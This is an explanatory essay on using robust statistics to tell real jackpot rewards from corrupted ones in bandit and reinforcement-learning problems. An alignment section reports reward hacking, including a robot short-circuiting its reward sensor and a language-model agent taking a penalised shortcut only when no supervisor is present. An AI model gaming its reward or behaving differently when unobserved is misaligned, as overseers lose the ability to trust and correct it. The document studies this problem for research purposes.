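# Telling real jackpots from corrupted rewards with robust statistics

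## Rewards, outliers and the basic ideas of robust statistics

Robust statistics deals with data in which some values may be wrong. Its methods aim to give sensible answers when copying mistakes, broken instruments or tampering have corrupted a small share of the data, and to lose little accuracy when all of the data is sound. In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the learner) takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and over time shifts towards actions that bring high rewards. Robust statistics becomes relevant when one reward is far larger than the rest, because it may record a real success or come from a fault in whatever produced it.

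Take an action that a learner has tried ten times, for rewards of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 1000. The average is 109. If the 1000 is an error, the other nine rewards average 10, and 10 is the better guess at what the action is worth. Now add another action that always pays 20. If the 1000 is real and such rewards turn up about once in ten tries, the learner should stay with the original action. If the 1000 is an error, it should switch. (Even if the 1000 is real, 109 is a shaky estimate, because more than nine tenths of the total comes from a single try.)

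The *true reward* is what an outcome is really worth, and the *observed reward* is the number the learner receives for it. A *jackpot* is an observed reward that is far above the rest and reflects the true reward. A *corrupted reward* is an observed reward that, for whatever reason, does not reflect the true one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats a badly chosen game score, a short-circuited sensor and a program that hijacks its own reward signal as cases of reward corruption, since in each case the learner receives a number other than the one its designers care about.

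### Bandits and regret

Most of the theory concerns a simplified problem called the *bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, or *arms*, without knowing their average rewards. In online advertising, a standard example, a platform picks an ad for each page view and earns money if the user clicks. Showing the ad with the best record brings in money now, while showing a less tested ad might reveal a better one.

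The *gap* of an arm, written Δ, is how far its average reward lies below that of the best arm. *Regret* is the true reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best arm. If the 1000 above is an error, the arm that gives 20 is best and the arm where the 1000 appeared has a gap of 10. A learner misled by the error into choosing that arm for a thousand rounds has a regret of 10,000. If the 1000 is real and the average is 109, the arm that gives 20 has a gap of 89, so a learner that discards the 1000 and settles on that arm loses 89 every round.

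Regret is measured in true rewards, which matters because a corrupted reward distribution may not have a finite average, as Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) point out in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*. Regret measured in observed rewards could then be meaningless. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, do use observed rewards, but they cap the total alteration at C, so their regret and the true regret can differ by at most 2C.

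### Heavy tails

How surprising the 1000 is depends on the distribution behind the rewards. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially as the values grow, and a light tail otherwise. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10, the chance that one of them exceeds 1000 is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. If the chance of exceeding x is instead (10/x)², a typical heavy tail, one reward in ten thousand exceeds 1000. A designer who allows for heavy tails therefore cannot conclude that the 1000 is an error as quickly as one who assumes light tails.

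Heavy tails are fairly common in practice. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2025) lists asset returns, the value of sales from online advertising and packet delays in networks as examples. With real data, it can also be unclear whether the tail is heavy or the records are wrong. Basu and colleagues describe a beekeeper who chooses a treatment against varroa mites each year and judges it by counting dead mites by hand. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the usual light-tailed model for counts, an average of 100 would come with a standard deviation of 10. The field data they cite has a standard deviation above 200. Some of that may be real variation and some of it miscounting, and Basu and colleagues write that the two are hard to separate. Researchers have mostly studied heavy tails and corruption separately. According to *Robust and Computationally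 Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), most work on heavy-tailed rewards in its branch of bandit theory still leaves out adversarial corruption.

### Models of corruption

To prove anything about corrupted rewards, one has to state how much corruption there is and who or what picks it.

The oldest model still in wide use comes from the statistician Peter Huber. Under *Huber contamination*, each reward comes from the true distribution P with probability 1−ε and from an arbitrary distribution H with probability ε, so the learner samples from the mixture (1−ε)P + εH. The number ε is the *contamination fraction*. Basu and colleagues describe it as a coin flip before every reward, independent of what the learner has done. The beekeeper's miscounts fit this model well. The number of errors in a sample is random. With ε = 0.1 and ten rewards, there is a 39% chance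 of exactly one corrupted reward, a 35% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) applies Huber's model to reinforcement learning and has to adjust its averaging method for this variation.

Under *strong contamination*, an adversary rather than chance decides which points are corrupted. The adversary inspects the finished sample, removes up to a fraction ε of the points and replaces them with any values. This is the main model in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), which gives data poisoning, in which an attacker plants fake examples in a system's training data, as one reason for studying outliers. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that a Huber adversary can only add points, while a strong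 adversary can also remove them. This difference matters a lot for jackpots, because given ten rewards and ε = 0.1, a strong adversary could replace a real 1000 with a 10 and leave no sign of the jackpot.

A *corruption budget*, C, limits the total amount of alteration, not the share of rewards altered. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, an adversary may change the rewards in every round, but the largest change in each round, added up over all rounds, must not exceed C. Their main example is click fraud. A bot runs searches that bring up a certain ad and never clicks on it, so the ad looks unpopular and a competitor's ad takes its place. Turning a 10 into 1000 uses 990 units of budget, as does changing 990 rewards by one unit each. Measured by ε, the first case is one corrupted reward and the second is 990. Lykouris and colleagues also keep all rewards between 0 and 1, so no single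 round can use more than one unit. Basu and colleagues put no limit on the size of an error, which is closer to the case of a 1000 among tens.

### Random corruption and fixed corruption

All of these models assume that sound rewards outnumber corrupted ones, at least in the long run. For some faults that fails badly.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. If that reading is 1000 and the robot returns to the shower ten times, the ten rewards have a mean and median of 1000 and include no outliers. If the shower is one of a thousand places in the house, only 0.1% of the places are corrupted, but all of the rewards received in the shower are.

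This corruption is fixed to a situation, and it calls for different remedies from corruption that strikes at random on each draw. The natural remedy for a random glitch is to try the action again. If the action's true reward is fairly steady, a few more tries produce numbers near 10 and expose the 1000 as a fluke. If the true reward varies a lot, more tries show only how often a 1000 turns up, not whether it is real. When the fault is fixed, trying again makes matters worse, because every repeat adds another false reading that agrees with the last. Everitt and colleagues say their problem is harder than ordinary noise for this reason, since the observed reward may be wrong even on average. They treat corruption as a property of the learner's current state and call their model a corrupt reward Markov decision process.

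Some cases fall in between, such as a restaurant with construction work next door, an example from Lykouris and colleagues. Its ratings drop during the work and then recover, so a diner learns much more by returning the next year than by returning the next day.

### M-estimators and the breakdown point

Robust statistics grew out of concern about problems less obvious than a 1000 among tens. Around 1960 the American statistician John Tukey asked what happens when data departs from the bell-shaped normal distribution by an amount too small to notice. In one test case he mixed normal data with a small share of values from a normal distribution three times as wide. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports that with 10% of such values, the efficiency of the average falls to about 70%, which means it wastes about 30% of the data. The median (the middle value) does better. According to Huber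 (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey was apparently the first to see how sensitive some standard methods are to such minor departures.

Hampel collected figures on such errors from several fields and judged that 5–10% wrong values are the rule. Medical records spot-checked at a clinic had 8–12% gross errors, and routine readings of earthquake recordings had 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected. Reward signals may have different error rates, but these figures make an ε of 0.05 or 0.1 a reasonable place to start.

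Huber turned Tukey's observation into a theory in a 1964 paper that introduced *M-estimators*. An M-estimator is the value θ at which the pulls of all the observations balance, or Σψ(x−θ) = 0, where the function ψ sets how hard an observation pulls at a given distance from θ. For the ordinary average, the pull equals the distance, so at the average of 109 the reward of 1000 pulls upwards by 891 and the other nine together pull downwards by 891. For the median, every observation pulls equally hard at any distance. Huber chose a ψ between these two, where the pull grows with distance up to a limit and then stays constant, so the reward of 1000 counts for no more than a moderately high reward would.

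Huber's method gives up a little accuracy on clean data in return for protection against bad data. In *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (Buja and Künsch, 2008), Huber credited the statistician Frank Anscombe with this idea of robustness as insurance. He also responded to an old criticism that the 1964 theory assumed errors were equally likely in both directions. That would be a serious weakness for rewards, since a false jackpot is an upward error. Huber said his 1968 paper had largely settled the matter by showing that essentially the same procedures are also optimal for lopsided errors and in finite samples.

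The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupted data that can move it arbitrarily far. For the average of ten rewards it is one tenth, because changing one reward is enough to push the average anywhere. For their median it is one half. If four of the ten rewards are replaced by huge numbers, the median still lies among the original values, but replacing a fifth can make it arbitrarily large. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalled introducing the idea in a 1968 doctoral thesis, under the influence of earlier work by Joseph Hodges. It was meant to show how far from the assumed distribution Hampel's other tool, which measures the effect of very small contamination, would still be useful. Hampel's definition concerned the limit of very large samples. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber introduced a version for finite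 samples, which is probably better known today. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) also cites them for the result that no estimate of a distribution's centre that shifts along with the data can have a breakdown point above one half.

A higher breakdown point is not automatically better. Huber called it just as foolish to insist uncritically on a value close to 50% as to use a method with one below 5% without thinking. Hampel pointed out in his 1973 survey that robust methods estimate where the bulk of the data lies, which is often what people want. But if the quantity itself varies widely and one needs its average, as with incomes, the rare large values belong in the estimate. Hampel saw no remedy except to take great care with the tails and "otherwise hope and pray". A learner that maximises reward has the same problem, because it needs the average of the true reward, including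 the jackpots.

### Why the question arises in AI alignment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Many AI systems learn from a reward that only approximates this intention, and maximising that reward makes even rare errors in it important. Suppose a thousand actions each have a true reward of 10, but a bug gives one of them an observed reward of 1000. A learner that picks actions at random will choose that action about once in a thousand tries, while a learner that picks the highest observed reward will choose it every time after first finding it.

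The usual name for this is *reward hacking*, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves for cases where the exploit targets the reward or the way of measuring it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured the effect in small grid-based games that keep a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one game a shortcut leads through a hazardous area, and a supervisor is present in only some rounds. The observed reward includes a penalty for the shortcut only when the supervisor is there, while the hidden score always includes it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 in hidden score. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, it went up, but the hidden score did not improve and in some cases fell. The false part of the reward in the shortcut game roughly doubles the score on average, so it stands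 out far less than a 1000 among tens. It also recurs whenever the model takes the shortcut with the supervisor absent, so a search for outliers would probably miss it.

Some evidence also suggests that training on rewards makes models more likely to look for exploits. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on tasks that allow software tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive, which seems right because the comparison covers only one pair of models under one test protocol.

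## What no method can tell apart from the rewards alone

When rewards are corrupted, more data reduces uncertainty only up to a point, even in Huber's model, where errors occur at random and uncorrupted rewards far outnumber them. Two arms with very different true rewards can produce the same distribution of observed rewards, in which case a learner facing one of them cannot tell which it is, however often it tries the arm.

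### Rare jackpots and rare errors

Suppose the contamination fraction ε is 0.01. Arm A always gives a reward of 1. Arm B gives a reward of 10,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is 10, so arm B is better.

An arm whose true reward is always 0 can look identical to B. This happens if one in a hundred of its observed rewards is an error, and one in ten of those errors reads 10,000 while the rest read 0. The learner then sees 10,000 with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and 0 otherwise. B produces the same frequencies if its errors follow its own reward distribution, which Huber's model allows, because such errors change nothing. Either arm will yield about a thousand rewards of 10,000 in a million tries.

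Since the learner sees the same rewards in both cases, it has to act the same way in both. If it always chooses A and the jackpots are real, it loses 9 per round. If it always chooses B and they are false, it loses 1 per round. If it chooses A in a tenth of the rounds, it loses an average of 0.9 per round in either case, and no other split has a better worst case. So the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

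### When two true distributions can look the same

In Huber's model, the observed rewards follow the mixture Q = (1−ε)P + εH, where P is the distribution of true rewards, H is the distribution of errors, and ε is the share of errors. Two true distributions P₁ and P₂ can look the same in the observed rewards if there are error distributions H₁ and H₂ that give both the same Q.

Whether such errors exist depends on the *total variation distance* between P₁ and P₂, written TV. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. For B and the worthless arm it is 0.001, the difference in their chances of paying 10,000. The two can look the same exactly when

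TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1−ε).

The two mixtures can be equal only if P₁ and P₂ differ by at most ε/(1−ε) on every event. Setting the mixtures equal and rearranging gives (1−ε)(P₁ − P₂) = ε(H₂ − H₁). H₁ and H₂ differ by at most 1 on any event, so the right-hand side is at most ε, and dividing by 1−ε gives the bound.

A smaller distance is always enough. If P₁ and P₂ are drawn as curves, the outline that follows the higher curve at each point has an area of 1 + TV under it. Scaling the outline by 1−ε reduces this area to (1−ε)(1 + TV), which is at most 1 whenever the condition holds. The scaled outline lies on or above both (1−ε)P₁ and (1−ε)P₂, so the errors can fill the gap in each case. If the total is still below 1, the errors can add the same remainder to both.

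With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.0101, about ten times the distance between B and the worthless arm. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this condition to derive a general lower limit on the error of any estimate from contaminated data.

Beyond the limit, more data helps. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) analyses a simple test between two candidate distributions. The test takes the event on which they differ most and checks which candidate's probability is closer to the observed frequency. If TV exceeds 2ε, the probabilities of the two kinds of mistake add up to at most 4 exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2) after n rewards. Suppose an arm truly pays 10,000 in 5% of tries, and we compare it with a worthless one at ε = 0.01. The test then checks whether 10,000s make up more than 2.5% of the observed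 rewards, and the bound falls below 5% after 10,000 tries and below 0.1% after 20,000. The bound does not apply to B, whose jackpots come in 0.1% of tries, however large n is.

### Bounds on the true frequency of a jackpot

Now suppose the learner observes 10,000 in 5% of tries and 0 in the rest, but does not know how many of the 10,000s are real. Because εH cannot be negative, (1−ε)P can be no larger than Q anywhere, so

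P ≤ Q/(1−ε).

With ε = 0.01, the true probability of a 10,000 is at most 0.05/0.99, or 5.05%. The true probability of a zero is at most 0.95/0.99, or 95.96%, so the true probability of a 10,000 is at least 4.04%. The arm's true average is therefore between 404 and 505, which makes it far better than A whatever the errors were.

The economists Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that error models from robust statistics allow bounds of this kind in general. For any event E, the true probability P(E) lies between

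(Q(E) − ε)/(1−ε) and Q(E)/(1−ε),

with the ends cut off at 0 and 1. Their 1992 working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, proves that nobody can justify a narrower interval without further information.

The lower end is above zero only if Q(E) is larger than ε. So a learner can show that some jackpots are real if jackpots turn up more often than errors could, but rarer jackpots need a further assumption. For B, with 10,000s in 0.1% of tries, the true average could be anything from 0 to 10.1. If 10,000s instead make up 5% of the rewards and errors at most 1%, at least four in five of the 10,000s are real, but the learner still can't tell which ones from the rewards alone.

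At ε = 0.03, the average of the arm with 5% jackpots lies between 206 and 515, and at ε = 0.05, it lies between 0 and 526. The arm is certain to beat A as long as ε is below about 4.99%. At the error rates Hampel considered normal, a learner that sees jackpots in one try out of twenty could not prove that any of them are real.

The lower end of the interval for an average is the mean of the observed rewards after dropping the highest share ε, and the upper end is the mean after dropping the lowest share ε. In the example with ten rewards, nine were between 8 and 12 and one was 1000. If they reflected the arm's long-run frequencies exactly, then at ε = 0.1 the true average would lie between 10 and about 120. The other arm pays 20, which falls inside that interval, so the ten rewards are not enough to tell which arm is better.

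Horowitz and Manski explain why the interval for the average can be finite even though one corrupted reward can move an average anywhere. Their interval describes what the truth could be once the observed distribution is known, whereas the breakdown point describes what errors could do before the data arrives. They also argue that statisticians should report a range when that is all the data supports, because a single estimate then makes little sense. This is good advice for a learner as long as the ranges of different arms do not overlap, but if they do, the learner still has to pick an arm.

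#### Errors that depend on the true reward

In Huber's model, errors occur independently of the true reward. Horowitz and Manski also consider errors that may depend on it, which is closer to strong contamination. The interval for P(E) then widens to between Q(E) − ε and Q(E) + ε. For the arm with 5% observed jackpots and ε = 0.01, the true jackpot frequency is between 4% and 6%, and the true average reward is between 400 and 600 if 0 and 10,000 are the only possible rewards.

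The main change is to the upper limit on an arm's true average, because errors can now hide jackpots as well as create false ones. Under Huber contamination, if an arm's observed rewards are all 1s in the long run, its true reward is always 1, because errors that don't depend on the true reward can't remove every other value. If errors may depend on the true reward, 1% of those 1s may have replaced jackpots of any size. The arm's true average then has no upper limit unless the designer knows a cap on the rewards.

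Horowitz and Manski applied both intervals to 1989 US household incomes. At most 12.1% of households had not given interviewers complete answers, and the Census Bureau had filled the gaps with guesses. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. If missing answers had nothing to do with income, the true share was between 44.8% and 58.6%. Without that assumption, it was between 39.4% and 63.6%. Horowitz and Manski could bound ε without using the income figures because the Bureau recorded how often interviews failed, but a learner that receives only rewards has no such record.

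### How large the unavoidable error is

The *minimax* error, which is defined before any rewards arrive, is how far off the best possible estimate of an arm's average would be if the errors in the rewards were as unhelpful as possible. Part of it comes from ordinary noise and shrinks as the learner collects more rewards. The part due to corruption does not shrink, and its size depends mostly on which jackpots the designer considers possible.

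Suppose the designer assumes only that the true rewards have a standard deviation of at most σ. Take an arm that always pays 0 and a jackpot arm that pays J with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The distance between their reward distributions is ε, which is within the limit, so corruption can make the two arms look the same. The jackpot arm has a standard deviation of J√(ε(1−ε)), so J can be as large as σ/√(ε(1−ε)). Its average is then εJ = σ√(ε/(1−ε)), slightly more than σ√ε. Whatever average a method reports, it will be off by at least half this amount for one of the two arms.

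Arm B has a standard deviation of about 316. With ε = 0.01, an arm with the same standard deviation could give a reward of about 3,180 once in a hundred tries. Its mean reward would be about 32 per try, but it could look just like an arm with a mean reward of zero.

Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026), in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, prove the corresponding result for strong contamination. With finite variance, the squared error is at least of order εσ², so the error itself is of order σ√ε. ("Of order" means up to a constant factor.)

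If the true rewards follow a normal distribution, the unavoidable error is only of order σε. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), a study of bandits with unbounded errors, shows that corruption can make two normal distributions with the same σ look the same exactly when their averages differ by at most 2σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. This is about 0.025σ at ε = 0.01 and 0.28σ at ε = 0.1. The proof builds the shared distribution by following the left-hand bell curve up to the midpoint between the averages and the right-hand one after it. The corrupted rewards are all modest values that either arm could have produced, so a search for outliers would not find them.

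The smaller error depends on assuming that rewards are normal, which rules out jackpots in advance. If the rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an average near 10, a reward of 10,000 is certainly false. Peng and colleagues show that the order σε also holds for heavy-tailed noise if the noise is symmetric or its distribution is known. These conditions also rule out B's problem. Symmetry would require every jackpot to have an equally likely disaster on the other side of the average, and a designer who knew the distribution of the noise would already know how often jackpots occur.

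Other assumptions lead to errors between these two or beyond them. A bound on the k-th moment limits the average of the k-th power of a reward's distance from the mean, and k = 2 means finite variance. Under this bound, the argument above allows a J of order ε<sup>−1/k</sup>. Since the jackpot arrives with probability ε, it can shift the average by order ε<sup>1−1/k</sup>. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) shows that some estimator matches this rate up to a constant. The table omits constants and gives errors in units of the spread that each assumption bounds.

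| Assumption about the true rewards | Order of the unavoidable error | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with known σ | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Bounded fourth moment | ε<sup>3/4</sup> | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Bounded variance | ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Bounded average distance from the mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No moment bound | no limit | no limit | no limit |

If the variance is bounded, making corrupted rewards a hundred times rarer reduces the unavoidable error only tenfold. If only the average distance is bounded, making them rarer does not reduce the unavoidable error at all, because a jackpot can grow in the same proportion as it becomes rarer. Without any moment bound, the jackpot's size J can be arbitrarily large at the same frequency, and so can the error.

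The same rates limit how well a learner can detect a change in an arm's average reward. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study how to detect a shift in the true average while data is still coming in. With k bounded moments (k at least 2), no method can reliably detect a shift smaller than order ε<sup>1−1/k</sup>. If the tails fall exponentially, the threshold is of order ε log(1/ε). If an arm started paying real jackpots that raised its average by less than the threshold, no method could reliably detect the change.

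### Why a bound on ε is necessary

All of these calculations take ε as given, but we can't determine it from the rewards alone, because any observed distribution could have arisen without errors. B's 10,000s are as consistent with an ε of 0 as with 0.001 or 0.01. Chen and colleagues therefore treat ε as impossible to estimate when the errors can follow any distribution.

A learner can produce a good estimate without knowing ε, for instance by using the median, but it cannot tell how good the estimate is. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from data so that it contains the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%, and its width has to allow for the errors. Agrawal and colleagues prove that valid confidence intervals for the true average are impossible in general unless the learner knows an upper bound on ε that is below one half. The learner does not need to know the exact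 value.

Their argument uses the case ε = 1/2. For any two distributions P₁ and P₂, the learner sees the same mixture, ½P₁ + ½P₂, whether the true rewards follow P₁ and the errors follow P₂ or the other way around. So an arm that shows 10,000 half of the time and 0 the other half may truly always pay 10,000 or never pay anything. In the earlier condition, ε/(1−ε) is now 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions.

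The problem is almost as hard when ε is just below one half. To show that an arm's average lies below some threshold, with error probability at most α, a learner needs at least log(1/α)/D rewards on average. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two contaminated distributions, one on each side of the threshold, that are hardest to tell apart. It measures how quickly they can be distinguished from data, and it falls to zero as ε approaches one half. A learner with no bound on ε must allow for values arbitrarily close to one half, so no finite number of rewards is enough.

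If a reward of 10,000 turns up in 5% of tries and ε could be anything below one half, the true frequency could be anywhere from 0 to almost 10%, and the true average reward anywhere from 0 to almost 1,000. The lower end stays at 0 until the 10,000s make up more than half of all observed rewards, which is too often for most people to call them jackpots.

The impossibility concerns the worst case, and the shape of the true distribution sometimes makes it possible to rule out errors. Suppose the rewards look perfectly normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learner wants to know whether errors could be hiding a true average of 1. A normal distribution centred on 1 produces values above 4 about once in 740 draws. Huber's errors replace rewards regardless of their size, so even if half of the rewards were errors, values above 4 would appear at least once in about 1,500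 draws. The learner sees them only once in about 32,000, so the true average cannot be 1. Checks like this depend on very rare values and need a lot of data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) constructs a valid interval for a normal average with unknown ε, and proves that the best such interval has to be exponentially wider than one that uses the true ε. The width also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution, and an arm that pays either 0 or 10,000 can't be checked this way because it has no tail.

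More recent papers reach similar conclusions about related problems. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds that estimating a success rate becomes fundamentally harder when ε is unknown. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) describes the known-ε case as well understood and the unknown-ε case as substantially harder.

Assuming more about the errors helps only partly. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) let errors shift an observation's average by any amount but require every observation, corrupted or not, to have the same kind of normal noise. Under this assumption, not knowing ε worsens the best estimates by at most a constant factor but still widens the confidence intervals. If the noise level σ is also unknown, no valid interval can be shorter than order σn<sup>−1/8</sup>.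 At that rate, halving the width takes 256 times as many rewards, compared with four times as many for ordinary noise.

In practice, a bound on ε has to come from outside the rewards, for example from an audit. If someone checks 300 rewards chosen at random and finds no errors, ε is below 1% with about 95% confidence. That would be enough for the arm with jackpots in 5% of tries, but B would need ε below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 checks without an error. Checking a few of the rewards of 10,000 directly would take much less work.

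## How robust estimators treat extreme rewards

A learner must estimate an action's value even when it cannot tell whether a reward of 1000 from that action is real. The estimator determines how much that reward counts. For M-estimators, the ψ-function specifies how strongly a reward at distance x from the estimate θ pulls on θ.

| Estimator | ψ(x) | Pull of a very distant reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | x | Grows without limit |
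| Median | −1 below θ, +1 above it | Constant |
| Huber's estimator | x between −k and k; beyond that, −k or k | Constant |
| Tukey's biweight | x(1 − (x/c)²)² between −c and c; beyond that, 0 | Zero |

With the biweight, the pull peaks at a distance of about 0.45c and then falls to zero. A learner that uses the biweight therefore ignores a distant jackpot, while one that uses Huber's estimator counts it as a fairly high reward.

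### The ten rewards, step by step

The ten rewards in the first example were 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 1000, with a mean of 109. The fifth and sixth in order are both 10, so the median is 10.

A sensible threshold k for Huber's estimator depends on how much the rewards normally vary. The usual measure of this is the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance from the median. Here the distances from 10 are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 990, so their median is 1. Multiplying by 1.4826 puts this on the same scale as the standard deviation of normal data. The usual k is 1.345 times that scaled value, so k is 1.99 here. With this choice, Huber's estimator is 95% as efficient as the mean on normal data.

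At θ = 10.25, the 1000 pulls upwards by the maximum of 1.99. The 8 is 2.25 below θ, so it pulls downwards by the same maximum, and the two cancel. The other eight rewards are all within the threshold, so their pulls cancel at their average, which is 82/8 = 10.25. All the pulls therefore sum to zero at 10.25, which makes it the Huber estimate.

For the biweight, the usual c is 4.685 × 1.4826 = 6.95, which also gives 95% efficiency on normal data. Any reward above about 17 then has no pull. The nine ordinary rewards are symmetric around 10, so the estimate is 10. But the equation has other solutions, such as θ = 1000, where the pulls also add up to zero because the nine ordinary rewards are out of range and the 1000 is at distance zero. To avoid such solutions, statisticians start the calculation from the median, which amounts to deciding in advance that the 1000 is the outlier.

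The measure of spread has to be robust too. The ordinary standard deviation of the ten rewards is 313, almost entirely because of the 1000. With k = 1.345 × 313 = 421, Huber's estimator counts the 1000 as only 421 above the estimate, but this still raises the estimate to 56.8.

### Trimmed mean, median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

Three other methods appear often in recent theory. A *trimmed mean* sorts the rewards, drops the same number at each end and averages the rest. Dropping the 8 and the 1000 leaves eight rewards with an average of 10.25. This equals the Huber estimate because the pulls of the 8 and the 1000 cancelled in that estimate. Dropping none gives the mean, and dropping as many as possible gives the median. A trimmed mean that drops one reward at each end can withstand one corrupted reward but not two, so its breakdown point for ten rewards is 0.2. In large samples, the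 breakdown point is about the share dropped at each end.

The *median-of-means* splits the rewards at random into blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Suppose the five blocks are (8, 11), (9, 10), (1000, 10), (9, 12) and (10, 11). The averages are 9.5, 9.5, 505, 10.5 and 10.5, and their median is 10.5. Another split can give a slightly different answer. An adversary can move the estimate arbitrarily far only by corrupting at least three rewards, each in a different block. With blocks of m rewards each, the breakdown point in large samples is about 1/(2m), so larger blocks give less protection.

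*Catoni's estimator* is an M-estimator whose ψ grows slowly. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, describe a common version with ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and the mirror image for negative x. The learner first divides every distance by a scale s. Lugosi and Mendelson suggest s = σ√(n/2) as one choice, where n is the number of rewards and σ their standard deviation. Using the σ of 1.48 from the median absolute deviation gives an s of 3.3 and an estimate of about 14.6 for the ten rewards.

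The logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit, so an adversary can in principle move this version of Catoni's estimator as far as they like with a single reward. Replacing the 1000 with increasingly large numbers shows how the methods differ.

| Estimate | With the 1000 | With 1,000,000 instead | Corrupted rewards needed to move it arbitrarily far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 109 | 100,009 | 1 |
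| Catoni, logarithmic ψ | 14.6 | 24.7 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one cut at each end | 10.25 | 10.25 | 2 |
| Median-of-means, five blocks | 10.5 | 10.5 | 3 |
| Huber | 10.25 | 10.25 | 5 |
| Biweight, started from the median | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Huber's estimator has a high breakdown point because it limits each reward's pull on the estimate to k. If m of the n rewards are enormous errors, together they pull the estimate up by mk. The other rewards can pull it down by up to (n−m)k, which is enough to offset the errors as long as these other rewards are the majority.

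Catoni also allowed other ψ-functions, including some that level off. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) cites a proof that Catoni's estimator works for ε up to 0.36, and proves that median-of-means works for ε up to 0.4. The result for Catoni's estimator can only hold if ψ levels off. For the logarithmic version, *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) also has to assume that the total pull of the corrupted rewards stays limited.

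*Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators* (Minsker, 2018) treats median-of-means and Catoni's estimator as special cases of a single method that averages the rewards in blocks and then applies an M-estimator to the block averages.

Even an estimator with a breakdown point of one half gets worse well before that point. In *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, Peng and Neykov (2026) prove this for normal data under strong contamination. An adversary who corrupts a share ε of n rewards can make the mean about as hard to estimate as it would be from n(1−2ε) clean rewards. Roughly speaking, each false reward can cancel out a true one. With 400 of 1,000 rewards corrupted, the learner may estimate the mean no better than it could from 200 clean ones.

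### Why methods for heavy tails can fail under contamination

Much of the theory of median-of-means and Catoni's estimator concerns heavy tails without corruption. Every reward is then accurate, but an unlucky sample can still give a bad estimate of the true mean. Suppose a learner has 1,000 rewards and accepts a failure probability α of about one in a thousand. If it knows only that the reward distribution has standard deviation σ, the best general guarantee for the sample mean is an error of at most about σ. Catoni's estimator guarantees an error of at most about 0.12σ.

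The scale s has to grow with the sample size n, roughly as σ√(n/(2 log(1/α))). Real extreme rewards contribute to the average, and with more data a learner can count them more fully without letting any single one dominate. More data does not reduce the problem of corrupted rewards in the same way, because they remain a share ε of the sample however large it gets.

If Huber's estimator uses a threshold of σ√n and 1% of the rewards are enormous errors, the estimate gets worse as the learner collects more data. Each error counts as a deviation of σ√n, so together the errors raise the estimate by about 0.01σ√n. That is 0.1σ after 100 rewards, σ after 10,000 and 10σ after a million.

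Median-of-means has the same problem if the number of blocks is fixed. In Lugosi and Mendelson's survey, it is 8 log(1/α), which is 24 blocks for 95% confidence at any sample size. With 10,000 rewards, each block holds about 417, and at ε = 0.01 the chance that a block contains no error is about 1.5%, so almost every block average is corrupted. De Juan and Mazuelas require more than 2εn blocks, so that even an adversary who puts every error in a different block can't corrupt half of them. Here, that means more than 200 blocks of fewer than 50 rewards each.

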